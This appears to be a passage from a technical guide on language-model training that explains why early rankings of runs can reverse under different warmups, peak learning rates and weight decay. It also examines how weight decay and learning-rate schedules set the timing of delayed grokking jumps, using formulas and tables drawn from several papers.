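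Developers should choose the rate on one set of questions and report the score on another. Otherwise they will pick lucky results, and the error will grow as they try more versions. They also need several repeats at the chosen rate. In Marin's experiment, four fine-tuning runs on the same base model gave scores from 0.31 to 0.80.

The result should include success within many tries as well as in one. Shen and colleagues studied this in chess, where they could check every move. Reinforcement learning steadily raised the share of puzzles that their models solved in one try, while the share solved within 16 tries hardly changed for the larger models. Further training could therefore make an answer that appears once in 16 tries reliable. It could also produce answers that did not appear in those tries, because on hard puzzles reinforcement learning brought out some correct moves to which the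 model had given a probability below 5%.

If the budget allows, the test should also include reinforcement learning. In the chess experiments, pretraining loss predicted scores after long reinforcement learning better than it predicted scores after supervised fine-tuning alone. A disappointing result after supervised fine-tuning may therefore reflect that stage more than the base model.

This test takes much less compute than pretraining. One round of supervised fine-tuning in the mathematics experiment of Shen and colleagues used about 0.46 billion tokens. Testing eight learning rates from two starting points, with three repeats of each, would take about 22 billion tokens. That is 11% of their small 200-billion-token run, and would be a far smaller share of a run of several trillion tokens. The best score is still only a lower bound on what the model could do, since another team may find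 a better recipe.

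## Checking whether an early ranking of runs will reverse

An annealed fork estimates how good a model would be if its developers finished training now. Developers often also need to know which of two runs will be better at the end of a much longer schedule. They usually compare the runs early and stop the one that is behind. This picks the wrong run if the loss curves would have crossed later, which can happen when the runs differ in warmup, peak learning rate, weight decay or optimizer. Some crossings come in the last fifth of training. Anyone watching the slower run catch up may mistake its progress for a sudden gain, even if a setting from the start of training caused it.

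### Longer warmups that start worse and end better

In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) trained models of 60, 100 and 350 million parameters on web text. Each run used a linear warmup followed by a constant learning rate and lasted up to 128,000 steps, or 16.8 billion tokens. At low peak learning rates, a short warmup was best regardless of training length, but at high peak rates, the best warmup was longer for longer runs. These results for the 60-million-parameter model show the pattern.

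| Steps trained | Best warmup at a peak of 0.0005 (steps) | Best warmup at a peak of 0.005 (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 256 | 768 |
| 16,000 | 256 | 2,000 |
| 32,000 | 256 | 4,000 |
| 64,000 | 384 | 20,000 |
| 128,000 | 768 | 30,000 |

At the higher peak learning rate, a developer who compared runs after 8,000 steps would pick a 768-step warmup, but the best warmup for the full run was about 40 times as long. In one pair of stable runs at a high peak rate, the run with the longer warmup was still behind after both warmups had ended and took the lead only later, so avoiding crashes doesn't explain the difference.

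High peak rates with long warmups also gave the best results overall. At 128,000 steps, the best 60-million-parameter run spent 23% of its steps warming up, the best 100-million run 39% and the best 350-million run 31%. Recent large models typically warm up for 500 to 8,000 steps. A 1,000-step warmup gave a loss 0.014 nats higher than the best warmup tested, averaged over all peak rates and over run lengths from 50,000 to 128,000 steps. That difference is about a fifth of what the falling learning rate contributed in the earlier worked example.

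The warmup rule can also change which peak learning rate looks best. It helped distort an influential scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020.

### Why the curves cross

Topollai and Choromanska explain the crossing with a quadratic loss, which is shaped like a bowl that is steeper in some directions than in others. In a direction with curvature $h$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$, so it multiplies the loss in that direction by $(1-\eta h)^2$.

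In a flat direction, the learning rate $\eta$ times the curvature $h$ is small and the loss falls faster at a higher learning rate, so warmup slows progress. In a steep direction, a single step reaches the minimum if $\eta h = 1$. If $\eta h$ is just below 2, each step overshoots and lands almost as high on the opposite side, so the error barely shrinks. Above 2, the error grows. A steep direction can therefore keep its error for a long time at the peak rate, while a warmup passes through the lower rates that would remove it.

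Let $\alpha$ be the value of $\eta h$ at the peak learning rate. Each step at the peak multiplies the loss in that direction by $e^{-\rho}$, and each step of a linear warmup multiplies it, on average, by $e^{-g}$, where

$$\rho = -2\ln|1-\alpha|, \qquad g = 2\left[1+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\ln|1-\alpha|\right].$$

In a very flat direction, $\rho \approx 2\alpha$ and $g \approx \alpha$, so a warmup step does half the work of a step at the peak. Once $\alpha$ exceeds about 1.28, $g$ is larger than $\rho$ and a warmup step removes more error. With one flat direction ($f$) and one steep direction ($s$), the loss after $T$ steps, $W$ of them warmup, is approximately

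$$L(W,T) = A_f\,e^{-\rho_f T + (\rho_f-g_f)W} + A_s\,e^{-\rho_s T - (g_s-\rho_s)W},$$

where $A_f$ and $A_s$ are the starting losses. A longer warmup raises the flat term and lowers the steep one. In a long run, the term that shrinks more slowly at the peak rate decides the outcome. The steep one is slower if $\eta h_s - 1 > 1 - \eta h_f$, which means

$$\eta > \frac{2}{h_f+h_s}.$$

Above this threshold, the best warmup in a long run approaches a fixed fraction of the run, while below it, no warmup is best.

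In a numerical example, $\eta h_f = 0.02$ and $\eta h_s = 1.99$, and the starting loss is 1,000 units in the flat direction and 50 in the steep one. One run starts at the peak learning rate and the other warms up over 20 steps. Each step at the peak rate leaves 96.04% ($0.98^2$) of the flat loss and 98.01% ($0.99^2$) of the steep loss. The tenth warmup step has $\eta h_s = 0.995$ and leaves only 0.0025% of the steep loss, so almost none of it remains when the warmup ends.

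| Step | Flat loss, no warmup | Steep loss, no warmup | Total, no warmup | Total, 20-step warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 445.7 | 33.4 | 479.1 | 655.1 |
| 50 | 132.6 | 18.3 | 150.9 | 194.9 |
| 100 | 17.6 | 6.7 | 24.3 | 25.9 |
| 150 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

When the warmup ends at step 20, the run that used it has a loss 37% higher than the run that started at the peak learning rate. Both runs use the same learning rate from then on, but the warmup run takes the lead at step 111. If the peak learning rate were 5% lower, each step at the peak would leave only 79% of the loss in the steep direction. That loss would then vanish quickly without any warmup, and the run that started at the peak would stay ahead.

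Real training adds noise and changing curvature. Topollai and Choromanska show that noise from small batches alone can produce the same kind of crossing, because large early steps move error from steep directions into flat ones, where it lasts longer. On curvature, they cite Dayal Singh Kalra and Maissam Barkeshli (2024), who attribute the benefit of warmup to the higher learning rates it allows later. The quadratic model suggests how this could work, since a step is stable only if $\eta$ is below $2/h$. If small early steps bring training to a region with lower curvature, it can then use a learning rate that would have caused divergence at the start.

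Across the experiments, higher peak learning rates required more warmup to avoid failure, as did larger models and smaller batches. But the shortest warmup that prevented failure was often far shorter than the best one, so a stable run may still have too little warmup.

Topollai and Choromanska trained without weight decay and let the weights grow freely, which is an important limit on the finding. Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, held the size of each weight matrix's direction fixed and learned its scale separately. In their 181-million-parameter model, dropping warmup lowered the final loss. Since growing weights lower the effective learning rate, the value of a long warmup may depend on how the weights grow. The two experiments also differ in optimizer and schedule, so comparing them doesn't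 isolate the effect of weight growth.

### Peak learning rates that trade places

OLMo 2's developers compared peak learning rates for their 7-billion-parameter model. They started from $3\times10^{-4}$ and also tried 2, 3, 4 and 10 times that rate, abandoning the highest because training became unstable. Among the other four, higher rates gave a lower training loss at first, but lower rates eventually gave a lower loss. For the two lowest rates, the loss curves crossed well past 200 billion tokens, so a 100-billion-token pilot would have ranked them in the wrong order for a run that continued past that crossing.

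The valley picture explains this crossing. Early in training, the valley floor drops quickly, so the extra progress from a higher rate lowers the loss by more than the extra bouncing raises it. Later the floor flattens, so the extra progress lowers the loss by less, while the extra bouncing still raises it by about the same amount. A cooldown should then remove most of the higher rate's disadvantage.

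To test this, the developers took the checkpoints at 300 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate linearly to zero. The table shows average scores on nine multiple-choice tests.

| Peak learning rate | After a 50-billion-token cooldown | After a 100-billion-token cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-4}$ | 62.5 | not tested |
| $6\times10^{-4}$ | 63.9 | 64.6 |
| $9\times10^{-4}$ | 64.1 | 64.5 |
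| $12\times10^{-4}$ | 63.6 | 64.2 |

The final training losses were almost the same, with the lowest learning rate doing slightly worse. The two lowest rates also performed about equally in a longer test, averaging 73.8 and 73.9 after 2 trillion tokens of training and a cooldown on 100 billion tokens of better data. However, the higher rate scored 2.8 points more on GSM8K, a result the developers think needs more study.

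In this comparison, neither the early lead nor the later one predicted a better finished model.

### Weight decay that pays off late

A run with weight decay can also look worse for most of training and still finish better. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the Chinchilla model, gives an early example in a footnote comparing AdamW with Adam, an older optimizer that does not apply weight decay separately as AdamW does. AdamW overtook Adam only about 80% of the way through the cosine schedule, but its final performance was notably better. If that schedule ended at a tenth of the peak learning rate, as in the paper's scaling experiments, the learning rate had fallen to about 19% of the peak by then. This timing fits the effective-learning-rate account of weight decay, in which the benefit appears late.

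Weight decay can also produce a crossing at a constant learning rate. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that trained a 162-million-parameter model for 16,000 updates, with weight decay only during the first 7,000. The optimizer was Muon, which gives each weight matrix an update of roughly controlled size. At update 8,000, the model's loss was 0.0237 nats higher than that of a run without weight decay. At update 14,400, it was 0.0373 nats lower. Warmup had ended long before the first measurement and cooldown had not yet begun by the second, so neither explains the reversal. A straight line between the two measurements puts the crossing near update 10,500, about two-thirds of the way through the run.

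Larger models showed bigger early deficits and, in one case, a much later crossing.

| Parameters | Share of run with weight decay | Deficit when decay ended (nats) | Point at which it took the lead | Final lead (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 44% | 0.262 | 73% | 0.0275 |
| 3.4 billion | 10% | 0.285 | 22% | 0.0112 |
| 3.4 billion | 19% | 0.297 | 38% | 0.0194 |
| 3.4 billion | 44% | 0.385 | 94% | 0.0050 |

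Developers would normally abandon a run that was 0.3 nats behind. Yet all four runs finished ahead of the run without weight decay. The last one overtook it only during the cooldown, which took up the final 10% of training.

Arefin and colleagues trace most of the effect to the size of the weights. Early decay shrinks the weights, so later updates are larger relative to them, even after decay stops. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the weight matrices were 12% to 16% of their usual size when decay ended, and still only 60% to 66% at the end of training.

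They tested this explanation by exchanging weight sizes between runs. At the point where decay ended, they rescaled the no-decay model's matrices to the smaller sizes from the early-decay model, keeping their directions. With 162 million parameters, the rescaled model finished with a loss of 3.1701, compared with 3.1694 for the early-decay model and 3.1866 for the unaltered no-decay model. The change in size alone therefore recovered 96% of the gain from early decay, and it recovered 91% in a model with 405 million parameters. Although the exchange lowered the final loss, at the first test afterward it had raised the loss by 0.062 nats in the smaller model and 0.174 nats in the larger one.

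Shrinking the weights does not always lower the loss. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the same amount of decay over an equally long period made the final loss worse when it began 60% of the way through training. With AdamW, early decay helped a 162-million-parameter model but raised the loss of a 405-million-parameter one by 0.0109 nats. Most configurations were run only once, but chance is unlikely to explain the main effect, because five repeats of a shorter 162-million-parameter experiment improved the loss by an average of 0.0172 nats, and the final losses of repeated runs had a standard deviation of only about 0.003. In the standard examples of grokking, weight decay also partly determines how long the delayed rise takes.

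### Which early comparisons to trust

To judge an early ranking, developers need to check separately whether it would hold after a cooldown and after further training, since it may hold after one but not the other.

For runs with the same peak learning rate but different warmups, the ranking usually stays the same after a cooldown. Topollai and Choromanska tested this on their 100-million-parameter model by forking runs at five points between 8,000 and 128,000 steps and lowering the learning rate to zero over 5,000 steps. Of 223 pairs of runs, 202 kept their order. The best warmup stayed the same in 22 of 30 comparisons, and where it changed, the best one after the cooldown was longer. Choosing the warmup by the ranking before the cooldown raised the loss after it by at most 0.009 nats. Once both warmups have ended, comparing two runs without a cooldown is a reasonable guide to which would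 be better if both finished now.

That result does not rule out a later reversal. A run with a short warmup may be ahead at step 8,000, both before and after a cooldown, and still be behind at step 128,000. A cooldown removes the extra loss caused by a high learning rate, but it cannot replace the progress a run would make in another 100,000 steps.

If two runs have different peak learning rates, developers should cool down a fork from each, using the same data and number of tokens, and compare the resulting models. The OLMo 2 results show that the ranking before cooldown can be worthless. If the cooled-down models are nearly equal, training stability may be the main reason to prefer one rate over the other.

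The next step is to measure the gap at several points after the learning rates become equal. In the quadratic example, the run with warmup was 37% behind at step 20, 29% behind at step 50 and 6% behind at step 100. A narrowing gap is a reason to keep both runs, but it doesn't prove that they will cross, because they may be approaching the same loss.

For warmup, developers can forecast the crossing instead of waiting for it. Topollai and Choromanska fitted their loss curves with

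$$L - L_\infty = \frac{A}{\tau^{p}} + \frac{K}{\tau^{q}\,(w_0+W)^{s}}, \qquad \tau = T-\tfrac{W}{2}.$$

The first power law describes ordinary progress, which a longer warmup slows. The second describes lingering error, which a longer warmup reduces. The small constant $w_0$ keeps the formula finite when there is no warmup. The formula was fitted to three runs with different warmups, using only checkpoints up to step 32,000, and then used to choose a warmup for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps.

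| How the warmup was chosen | Average loss above the best tested warmup (nats) |
|---|---|
| Formula fitted to three short runs | 0.0025 |
| Best of the three runs at step 32,000 | 0.0076 |
| Always 1,000 steps | 0.0138 |

The three short runs contained enough information to choose well, but picking the current leader left much of it unused. The formula also worked over a longer range. Using runs of 50,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.005, it recommended a warmup of about 451,000 steps for a one-million-step run. That run finished at a loss of 3.303 nats, compared with 3.322 for a 1,000-step warmup. The three fitting runs should cover a wide range of warmup lengths, because the forecasts were much less reliable when all three warmups were long.

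No comparable formula exists for the weight-decay crossings. Arefin and colleagues' equations describe how the weights and relative steps change, but do not predict the loss. Developers can, however, record the size of the weight matrices in both runs. If the sizes still differ substantially, the runs are learning at different effective rates even when the plotted learning rates match, and the early ranking could still reverse. Waiting for the sizes to match isn't practical, since they still differed at the end of the 1.4-billion-parameter run.

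How long to wait before ranking runs therefore depends on what differs between them. If they differ in warmup, a fit to the first quarter of training may be enough. If they differ in weight decay or optimizer, only a comparison at the planned end of training is dependable, because known reversals have come 73%, 80% and 94% of the way through training.

The ranking of shorter runs can reverse with more training even when each run completes its own cooldown. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, Everett and Qiu (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer and run length, in models of 51 to 253 million parameters. With about 20 training tokens per parameter, a linear decay to zero gave a lower final loss than a cosine decay to zero for all four optimizers tested. With 8 and 32 times as much training, cosine was better. Muon also did better than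 another optimizer, SOAP, in shorter runs, but SOAP did better at the longest run lengths in the two smaller models.

If a full-length comparison takes too much compute, a smaller model trained to the end may be a better guide than the large model stopped early. Arefin and colleagues chose the 44% weight-decay schedule on their 162-million-parameter model and used it unchanged at 1.4 billion. It finished within 0.002 nats of the best schedule they found at the larger size, even though it had looked very poor for most of the run. This method leaves open what to hold constant as the model grows. At 3.4 billion parameters, applying decay for the same share of training improved the result by 0.005 nats, while applying it for the same number of updates as at 1.4 billion improved it by 0.019.

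*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) recommends tuning the learning rate and weight decay together and reporting results at several run lengths, including the planned final one. Until those results are available, early scores are best used to decide which runs get more training. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) uses early scores this way in preference tuning, a later stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, because rankings there keep fluctuating even after they become informative. A developer who pauses a run should save its optimizer state along with its weights, so that training can resume if the current leader's advantage starts to shrink.

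## Dating a delayed jump when weight decay sets the clock

Weight decay can also determine when a jump happens within a single run. The clearest cases come from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later becomes accurate on examples it has not seen. Under AdamW the learning rate scales the decay, so if weight decay controls the length of this delay, the learning rate does too. A developer could then estimate when the jump would happen, and a learning-rate schedule could delay it past the end of the run.

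### Memorising first, generalising later

Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in small networks trained on modular arithmetic. In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed value $p$, as hours do on a clock. With $p = 97$, the sum of 50 and 60 is 13. There are only 9,409 possible questions, so researchers can train a network on half of them and use the other half to test whether it has learned the rule.

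Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0. In nine of ten runs, accuracy on the training sums reached 99% by step 800. Accuracy on the unseen sums reached 99% at step 1,840 on average.

Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed such a network in 2023. It had learned to represent numbers by a small set of frequencies and to combine them with a trigonometric identity. In effect, it placed each number at an angle on a circle and added the angles, which makes the wrapping automatic. They also found internal measures that improved smoothly before accuracy jumped. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) describes these measures as separating memorisation, the formation of the general solution and the removal of the memorised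 one.

The March 2026 experiments by Truong and colleagues are consistent with this. They measured how much of the network's output pattern lay outside the frequencies that the final solution uses. This share would be 78% to 92% for a pure lookup table, but in the networks it was only about 12% before the jump and 0.25% after it. Much of the structure was therefore in place while accuracy on unseen sums was still poor.

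Accuracy can rise suddenly even when the model's internal growth is smooth. An answer changes from wrong to right only when the correct answer's score exceeds the highest score among the wrong answers. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy rises sharply if this happens for many questions at about the same stage of training.

### How long the weights take to shrink

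In the simplest account of the delay, memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than learning the general rule. Once the network has memorised its examples, the gradients are close to zero and weight decay is the main force still changing the weights. It slowly shrinks them until the general solution replaces the memorised one.

Suppose that after memorisation only weight decay acts. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, each step multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$. Let $V$ be the squared norm, which is the sum of the squares of all the weights. Each step multiplies it by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$, so after $n$ steps

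$$V_n \approx V_{\text{mem}}\,e^{-2\eta\lambda n},$$

where $V_{\text{mem}}$ is the value at memorisation. If the jump comes when $V$ has fallen to $V_{\text{post}}$, the delay is

$$n = \frac{\ln(V_{\text{mem}}/V_{\text{post}})}{2\eta\lambda}.$$

Halving either the learning rate or the weight decay doubles the delay. The ratio of norms matters much less because the delay depends on its logarithm.

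Truong and colleagues also define $V$ as the squared norm of all the weights, but their formula has $\eta\lambda$ where the one here has $2\eta\lambda$. They fitted the shrinkage of $V$ in their runs and found a rate of $1.41\,\eta\lambda$, which they read as AdamW speeding up the decay by 41%. Compared with $2\eta\lambda$, however, this rate is about 30% slower than decay alone would produce. We would expect this if small remaining gradients still push the weights outwards.

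### The formula against measured delays

The March sweep kept the learning rate at 0.001 and used ten seeds for each weight decay. The measured delay in the table is the interval between memorisation and grokking, worked back from an adjusted figure in the paper. The last column is calculated using the formula with $2\eta\lambda$.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean grokking step | $V_{\text{mem}}$ | $V_{\text{post}}$ | Measured delay | Calculated delay |
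|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | none by 15,000 | 14,686 | 11,877 | none | none |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 12,100 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 | 4,200 | 3,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 | 2,150 | 2,400 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 | 990 | 1,150 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,700 | 599 | 602 | not given | 0 |

Between 0.1 and 1.0, the calculated delay is within about 20% of the measured one. Using $\eta\lambda$ instead would double every prediction, and using the fitted rate would raise each by 42%. The agreement may be partly luck, because two errors offset each other. The weights shrink more slowly than the formula assumes, which makes the calculated delay too short. But $V_{\text{post}}$ is the norm after the jump, when the weights may have kept shrinking, which would make the calculated delay too long.

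The run in the 0.01 row probably stopped too early to show the jump. Truong and colleagues say that weight decay this weak leaves no gap in norm to drive the change. But $V$ had already fallen by 19% when training ended, close to the 25% that weight decay alone would produce. If the jump needs a norm of about 2,000, as it did at 0.1, then by the formula it would come roughly 100,000 steps after memorisation, far beyond the 15,000-step limit.

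A weight decay of 2.0 keeps the norm low from the start. Seven runs failed, and the other three took more than 40,000 steps to succeed, even though the average norm was nearly the same before and after. These three runs are hard to reconcile with the same paper's theorem that a delay requires a fall in norm.

The formula also does poorly when the task changes. On modular multiplication with $p = 97$, the squared norm fell from 9,622 to 394, so the formula gives a delay of 1,600 steps, but the measured delay was 3,320. For addition in a comparable set of runs, the formula gives 1,320 steps and the measured delay was 950. The norms account for only a small part of the difference in delay between the two tasks.

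A separate sweep shows a larger gap. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained two-layer transformers on addition and multiplication together, also at a learning rate of 0.001. Addition reached 90% on unseen questions after the following numbers of steps, averaged over three seeds.

| Weight decay | Steps | Weight decay × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,333 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,134 |
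| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,540 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,033 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,797 |

For weight decay between 0.1 and 0.5, the delay is close to inversely proportional to weight decay, as the formula requires. But shrinkage alone cannot explain the length of the delay, because almost 98,000 steps of pure decay at a weight decay of 0.1 would divide the squared norm by more than 300 million. The formula can therefore correctly predict how the delay changes with weight decay and still be useless for predicting when the jump will happen in a new kind of model.

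In one kind of model, the delayed jump can be forecast at the moment of memorisation. Truong and colleagues measured $V$ at that point, fitted its decline over the next 100 steps, and extrapolated to predict when the jump would come. Over 60 seeds the average error was 34.6%, and 57 of the forecasts were too late. Replacing the fitted rate with $2\eta\lambda$ would turn the average overestimate of 34% into an underestimate of about 5%, but that correction is post hoc. The delay varies by about 19% between seeds, which limits how accurate any such forecast can be.

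### What a schedule does to the clock

When the learning rate changes during a run, each step shrinks the weights by a different amount. The product of learning rate and steps becomes the summed learning rate since memorisation, $S$, and the jump comes when

$$S = \frac{\ln(V_{\text{mem}}/V_{\text{post}})}{2\lambda}.$$

With the norms measured at a weight decay of 0.1, the required sum is 9.67. The table applies this sum to several schedules that start at memorisation with a learning rate of 0.001.

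| Schedule after memorisation | Summed learning rate | Share of required sum | Predicted jump, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant for 10,000 steps | 10 | 103% | 9,700 |
| Cosine to zero over 10,000 steps | 5 | 52% | never |
| Constant, then linear cooldown over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps | 9 | 93% | never |
| Cosine to zero over 20,000 steps | 10 | 103% | 14,500 |
| Cosine to zero over 30,000 steps | 15 | 155% | 10,700 |

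The constant run reaches the required sum just before it ends. The cosine run of the same length reaches about half, and its squared norm stops at about 4,900 instead of falling below 1,942. Its learning rate is then zero, so running it longer would change nothing. A developer who compared the two runs would see an ability only in the first, although the model, data and number of steps were the same.

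This table is a deduction from the formula. The March experiments kept the learning rate constant within each run. A direct test would copy a network just after memorisation and train one copy under each schedule. At this setting the measured delay was a quarter longer than the calculated one, so both copies should train for about 12,500 steps.

Existing experiments suggest that the summed learning rate is only a rough clock for grokking. In another March sweep, at a weight decay of 1.0, Truong and colleagues lowered the constant learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. The learning rate multiplied by the grokking step, which would stay constant if only the sum mattered, rose from 1.7 to 10. Their straight-line fit of grokking time against the inverse of the learning rate has an $R^2$ of 0.92, but it predicts a negative grokking step for the two highest rates.

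*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), by contrast, reports a weaker dependence on learning rate and weight decay than the simple formula predicts. Across 297 runs that grokked, the time to generalise varied as the learning rate to the power −0.50 and weight decay to the power −0.64, where the formula has −1 for both. The amount of training data had a larger exponent than either.

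The prediction for the cosine run still holds under both results. If progress per step is proportional to the square root of the learning rate, a cosine decay to zero makes 64% as much progress as a run at a constant rate. In the March sweep of learning rates, cutting the rate tenfold from 0.001 made grokking take 57 times as long. With that steeper dependence, the cosine run makes about 40% as much progress. Both figures assume that progress at different learning rates can simply be added together, which still needs to be tested by experiment.

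The closest test of how a learning-rate schedule shifts a jump timed by weight decay comes from Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*. They trained small transformers on a fifth of all sums modulo 117 for a million steps. Almost every network fitted the training sums within about a thousand steps. Raising the learning rate again later could set off grokking at any point they chose, so a learning rate that is too low can delay a jump that a higher one would trigger. However, they rescaled the weights to a fixed norm after each step, so the experiment does not show that weight decay set the timing. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) uses warmup followed by cosine decay, but no weight decay.

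If the deduction holds, lowering the learning rate slows the process that leads to a grokking jump, whereas for the benchmark scores in earlier sections it removed noise and revealed progress the model had already made. An annealed fork from shortly before the jump could therefore score as badly as the raw checkpoint and give no warning. For the same reason, weight decay probably didn't set the timing of a jump that comes late in a cooldown to zero.

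### Holding the weights at a chosen size

The delay formula is consistent with the network generalising once its weights are small enough. But the weights might instead shrink because the network is moving to a solution that needs smaller weights. To distinguish these explanations, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) controlled the weight norm directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. Several of them had also worked on the March paper.

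Two-layer networks first trained freely on sums modulo 59. Networks with very different amounts of training data grokked at almost the same norm (the ordinary norm, the square root of $V$), between 54.8 and 56.4. Repeat runs then rescaled the weights at every step, from a point after memorisation, to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that critical value. The table gives the median grokking step over 16 seeds.

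| Norm, relative to critical value | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at every norm in the table, so none of these values is a threshold for grokking. But the delay grew exponentially over most of the range, roughly doubling for each 10% increase in the norm. Rescaling the weights once and then letting them change freely altered the grokking time by only about 15%. The size of the weights therefore influences how fast the network finds the general solution, but the weights have to stay large or small for a long time to have much effect.

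These results mean that, in a free run, the delay formula gives the time when the weight norm reaches the narrow range where the jump tends to come. Grokking gets steadily faster as the weights shrink, and the range is narrow because the wait is so sensitive to the norm. A run whose learning rate stops at a tenth of its peak instead of zero could still grok later with larger weights, so "never" in the schedule table applies only to schedules that end at zero.

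The experiments also show that a short training run can miss a delayed jump. At a learning rate of 0.001, with the norm 30% above the critical value, no network grokked before step 20,000. The researchers had earlier concluded that large weights prevent grokking, but at every learning rate they tried, at least 12 of the 16 networks had grokked by step 30,000.

The effect depends on the architecture. Most language models contain normalisation layers, which rescale the network's signals so that enlarging the preceding weights barely changes the output. In a one-layer attention model with such layers, holding the size of any one group of weights fixed changed the grokking time by at most a factor of about two. When Truong and colleagues removed the layers, the delay again grew exponentially with the norm, about twice as steeply as in the first network.

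Weight size can still affect training in networks with normalisation layers, because larger weights lower the effective learning rate. Lyle and colleagues argue that this rate, rather than the norm itself, drives grokking. The norm had a much larger effect than the rate in the June experiments, but those networks had no normalisation layers, which Lyle and colleagues' method relies on. Each account may be right for the networks it was tested on.

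### An exactly solved case

In linear models, we can work out which part of the shrinkage matters. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, considers directions in which the weights can move without changing any prediction on the training data. Some of these directions also leave predictions on new data unchanged, so shrinkage along them has no effect. Others change predictions on new data, and memorisation leaves arbitrary values along them that only weight decay removes, because the training loss cannot correct them.

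If such a component starts with size $q_0$ and has to shrink to $\varepsilon$, ordinary decoupled weight decay takes

$$n \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{q_0}{\varepsilon}$$

steps. The formula has no factor of two because $q_0$ and $\varepsilon$ are sizes, not squares. With an older method called L2 regularisation, the decay passes through the optimizer's momentum (a running average of recent updates). The delay is then shorter by a factor of $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the fraction of the average that the optimizer keeps at each step. At the common value of 0.9, two runs with the same learning rate and nominal weight decay would differ tenfold in their delay.

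In a simulated model with 60 weights and eight training examples, Kim could calculate every quantity in advance. Across 36 combinations of settings, the measured delays were within 2.2% of the predicted ones. Multiplying the hidden component by a constant changed the delay by the predicted amount without changing the model's predictions on the training examples.

A small nonlinear network trained on sums modulo 17 matched the theory less closely. It fitted the training data by step 400 and passed 90% on unseen sums at about step 10,500. Across 27 combinations of settings, the runs that reached 90% took a time almost exactly proportional to the predicted clock. But the hidden component, as measured at step 2,000, shrank several times more slowly than the theory requires, because the network's internal features were still changing and the directions that mattered kept moving. All of these runs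 used one seed, and the theory does not cover AdamW.

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that linear regression with weight decay can overfit early, predict badly for a long time and eventually reach an arbitrarily small error. They also showed that changing the training settings can lengthen or remove the delay.

More than one process can produce a delay that scales as $1/(\eta\lambda)$. Pracher and colleagues derive this scaling from a different process, in which weight decay leaves a small error on the training data and that error drives the network to build better features. They confirmed the scaling on a grid of 84 by 90 settings for a simple network and 42 by 45 for a small transformer. Linear models show the same scaling even though their features are fixed, so plotting delay against learning rate and weight decay is not enough to determine which process caused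 it.

### Delays that need no weight decay

Gning and Dohmatob proved in October 2026 that grokking can occur with no weight decay. Their model sorts examples into two classes. One input feature always identifies the class but is very faint, and hundreds of louder features are pure noise. The model first fits its training examples mostly with the noise, which happens to correlate with the labels in a small sample. It learns the faint feature much later. For $n$ examples, $d$ noisy features and a signal of strength $\varepsilon$, the time this takes is proportional to

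$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon(1-d/n)}.$$

The delay is longer when the signal is weaker or when the examples outnumber the features by less. Weight decay also lengthens the delay, whereas it shortened it in the modular arithmetic sweeps. In one experiment with 400 examples and 360 noisy features, the model reached 95% on new data without weight decay but never did with a weight decay of 0.001.

The schedule would still matter in this model. The theory uses continuous time, which corresponds to the summed learning rate for small steps of plain gradient descent. A cosine schedule would then provide half as much time as a constant one. This too is a deduction, but it means that a jump can respond to the schedule without involving weight decay.

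Sudden instability may also trigger a delayed jump. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) describes an argument that networks trained with Adam and no regularisation grok only after a "slingshot", an abrupt explosion in the training loss. In such a run, the training loss would spike before accuracy rose, and, according to earlier work cited by Lyle and colleagues, the norm of the weights would grow rapidly instead of shrinking as it does when weight decay sets the timing. The timing of a spike is also hard to forecast from the learning rate and weight decay alone.

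It is unclear how necessary weight decay is for grokking on modular arithmetic. Xu saw no grokking at zero weight decay in up to 250,000 steps. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay as a threshold that decides whether the frequency-based solution forms at all. But Truong and colleagues cite reports of grokking on images and film reviews without weight decay, where the norm increased.

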